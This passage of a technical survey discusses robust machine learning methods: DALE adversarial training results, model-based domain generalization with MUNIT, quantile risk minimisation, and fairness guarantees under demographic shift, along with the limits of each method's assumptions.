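| DALE, limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, limit 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
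| DALE with ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

DALE with a limit of 0.8 was the only method in the comparison with at least 85% accuracy on clean images and more than 50% under attack. Robey and colleagues credit the adaptive multiplier for DALE's success, but that claim is weakened by the result for a fixed weight of 0.1, which did better on both measures than DALE with a limit of 0.5.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) repeats the test of the limit with a larger network. As before, raising the limit lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack. The thesis evaluates a newer training method with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The 20-step attack in the table is a much weaker test, so the 2021 figures probably overstate how robust the networks were.

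### A model of how domains differ

When two hospitals stain tissue samples with different dyes, their images differ by more than small pixel changes. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) learn such differences from data. They assume that a function G(x, e) turns an underlying image x into the image that domain e would have recorded. They also assume that the label depends on x but not on e, so whether cells are labeled cancerous does not depend on which hospital photographs them.

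The aim is a low average loss in the worst domain, including domains that supplied no data. Robey and colleagues restrict the search to predictors with

f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every domain e.

If a predictor's outputs do not change across domains, and the labels do not change either, its average loss is the same in every domain. The worst-case problem therefore reduces to minimising one average loss under this invariance constraint. In practice, the predictions may differ across domains by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of up to a tolerance γ.

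Training starts by constructing G. An image-translation network called MUNIT learns from the training domains to separate an image's content from its style. Each round of predictor training then works as follows.

1. Generate a second version of each image with a randomly chosen style.
2. Measure the average divergence between the predictions for the two versions.
3. Update the predictor to reduce its ordinary loss plus λ times this divergence.
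4. Raise λ if the divergence exceeds γ and lower it otherwise.

The theory has a multiplier for each domain, but the algorithm uses a single λ for all of them. It therefore limits only the average divergence over styles, so a rare style can still have a large divergence.

With high probability, the value D̂★ of the sample dual problem satisfies

|P★ − D̂★| ≤ Lγ + kν(1 + Λ) + O(√(log N / N)),

where P★ is the best loss under exact invariance and N is the number of samples. L is the rate at which the best loss changes with the tolerance, ν is the error from using a network instead of an arbitrary function, Λ is the total of the multipliers in a slightly stricter problem, and k is a constant. Like the earlier theorems on the duality gap, this bounds a value and does not show that the trained predictor is invariant.

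The bound also has no term for domains missing from the training data. Suppose that colour determines the label exactly in the only training domain, while shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Another domain swaps the colours. An invariant predictor has to ignore colour, so its error is at least 25%. But nothing in the training data penalises using colour, so training can reach zero error. This 25-point gap remains for any N. The bound can therefore hold only if the training domains include every kind of change that matters. It also assumes the true G, which MUNIT only approximates.

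The benchmark results, all percentages of correct answers on domains held out of training, differ greatly between datasets.

| Dataset | Domains | Ordinary training | Best other method | Model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 73.3 | 62.1 | 94.8 |
| FMoW | Sets of aerial images | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 83.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 |
| ColoredMNIST | Links between colour and digit | 36.7 | 40.7 | 68.5 |

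Camelyon17 contains images of possibly cancerous cells. Images from different hospitals differ mainly in colour and brightness, and MUNIT can imitate those differences well. Replacing MUNIT with ordinary colour and brightness changes gave slightly weaker but still strong results, so much of the gain may come from knowing that colour should not matter. Aerial images from different domains probably differ in ways that are harder to imitate. On PACS, the gain came mainly from sketches, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 85.2%, while accuracy on art fell from 83.2% to 80.6%.

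ColoredMNIST violates the assumptions because a digit's colour depends on its label, and this dependence changes between domains. The method still works because MUNIT recolours the digits and the constraint then keeps the predictor from using colour. A fixed λ gave an average accuracy of 58.1%. It came within half a point of the adaptive version in one domain and beat it by about five points in another. In the third, where the link between colour and label reverses, it reached only 27.2%, compared with 63.5% for the adaptive version.

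Robey's thesis presents the model-based method with the same four benchmarks. Its next chapter gives up the requirement to perform well in every domain.

### Most domains instead of all

Quantile risk minimisation, which Eastwood and colleagues introduced in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), assumes that domains themselves come from a probability distribution. Each predictor f then has a random average loss R_e(f), which depends on the domain e that happens to occur. The method solves

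minimise t over f and t, subject to P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

where P is probability over domains and α is the share of domains in which the predictor must do well. With a fixed limit c in place of t, this is a chance constraint in which each "case" is a whole domain.

Suppose predictor A has a loss of 0.1 in 95% of domains and 0.9 in the rest, while predictor B has a loss of 0.3 everywhere. Minimising the worst case selects B. Quantile risk minimisation selects A when α is 90% and B when α is 99%. As with any chance constraint, the size of the losses in the worst 1 − α fraction of domains does not affect the choice.

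To train a predictor, one computes its average loss in each training domain, fits a smooth distribution to these few averages, and adjusts the predictor to lower the chosen quantile of that distribution. A large sample from each domain makes the averages accurate, but the number of domains determines how well one can estimate the quantile.

The number of training domains is often very small. PACS has four domains, which leaves three for training when one is held out. A predictor that fails in 10% of all domains would pass in three randomly chosen ones with probability 0.9³, or 73%. For 95% confidence that a single predictor fixed in advance fails in at most 10% of domains, it must pass in all of 29 randomly chosen domains. If training selects from a thousand predictors, the number rises to 94, by the counting argument used for pointwise limits. These calculations assume that the domains are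 a random sample, so they do not apply to three hospitals that volunteered their data.

Robey's thesis includes tests of quantile risk minimisation on larger datasets, including iWildCam (animal photographs from camera traps) and OGB-MolPCBA (molecules). Camera traps suit the method better than art styles do, because there can be hundreds of traps and new ones resemble the old ones.

Fairness requirements call for a guarantee on one particular new population, not on most populations. Giguere and colleagues provide one in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022). They assume that the shares of demographic groups change but the distribution of people within each group does not, and that the user knows the new shares or can give a range for each. Their method trains a candidate on one part of the data, then uses the other part to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's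 unfairness under the least favourable permitted shares. It returns the candidate only if this bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. The probability of returning an unfair predictor is therefore at most the chosen δ.

This matters even when a bank already compares men with women, because the mix within each gender can change. Suppose a candidate model approves 60% of men, 60% of women in most regions and 55% of women in one region. That region's share of female applicants may rise to 40%, and the gap between men and women would then be 0.4 × 0.05 = 2 percentage points, where the limit is 5 points.

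| Women sampled from the region | Margin on their approval rate (95% confidence) | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | 6.9 points | No solution |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 3.5 points | Candidate returned |

For simplicity, the table treats the other approval rates as known. In the first row, the method rejects a fair candidate because there are too few data to show that it is fair. The method would also return no solution if the requirement were impossible to meet, so the user cannot tell from that answer whether the data were too few or the requirement was impossible. Quantile risk minimisation always returns a predictor, but it provides no certificate for the population the user will encounter.

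### Whether the assumed shifts are the right ones

A common objection to all these methods is that their guarantees may not hold if the actual shift falls outside the assumed set. A Wasserstein ball may be too small, a new hospital may differ in more than its dyes, and people within a demographic group may change. Defenders reply that ordinary training implicitly assumes that nothing will change, and that an explicit assumption can at least be tested.

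The staffing study supports the reply. The forecasts alone show that the high-demand distribution is more than thirty times as far from the training data as the radius allows. Before assigning anyone to a shift, a manager could have learned from new forecasts that the guarantee no longer applied.

Confirming that a new distribution lies inside the ball is much harder. The error in estimating a Wasserstein distance from N samples can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d) in d dimensions. The staffing forecasts have 20 dimensions, so halving the error could take about a million times as much data. Comparing one shift at a time is easy and can prove that the distance is too large, but it can miss changes in how the shifts vary together.

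Some parts of the assumption are also easier to test than others for the other methods. A bank can measure each group's new share and check approval rates within groups. A hospital can check whether MUNIT reproduces another hospital's colours, but it needs new diagnoses to find out whether doctors there label the same cells differently. Once enough data from the new distribution are available, it is usually simpler to check directly whether the predictor stays within the limit, so the assumption matters most before then, when there is little data to test it with.

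The methods can also help when their assumptions fail, as they did on ColoredMNIST and in the staffing problem. This is a good reason to try them, but the evidence for these gains comes from experiments, not from the guarantees, and much of it involves artificial shifts. Pourahmadi and colleagues raised demand in a simulation, and Li and colleagues tested their rules on simulated demand for two products. On benchmarks with natural shifts, the model-based method raised accuracy by more than 20 points across hospitals but by only one point on aerial images.
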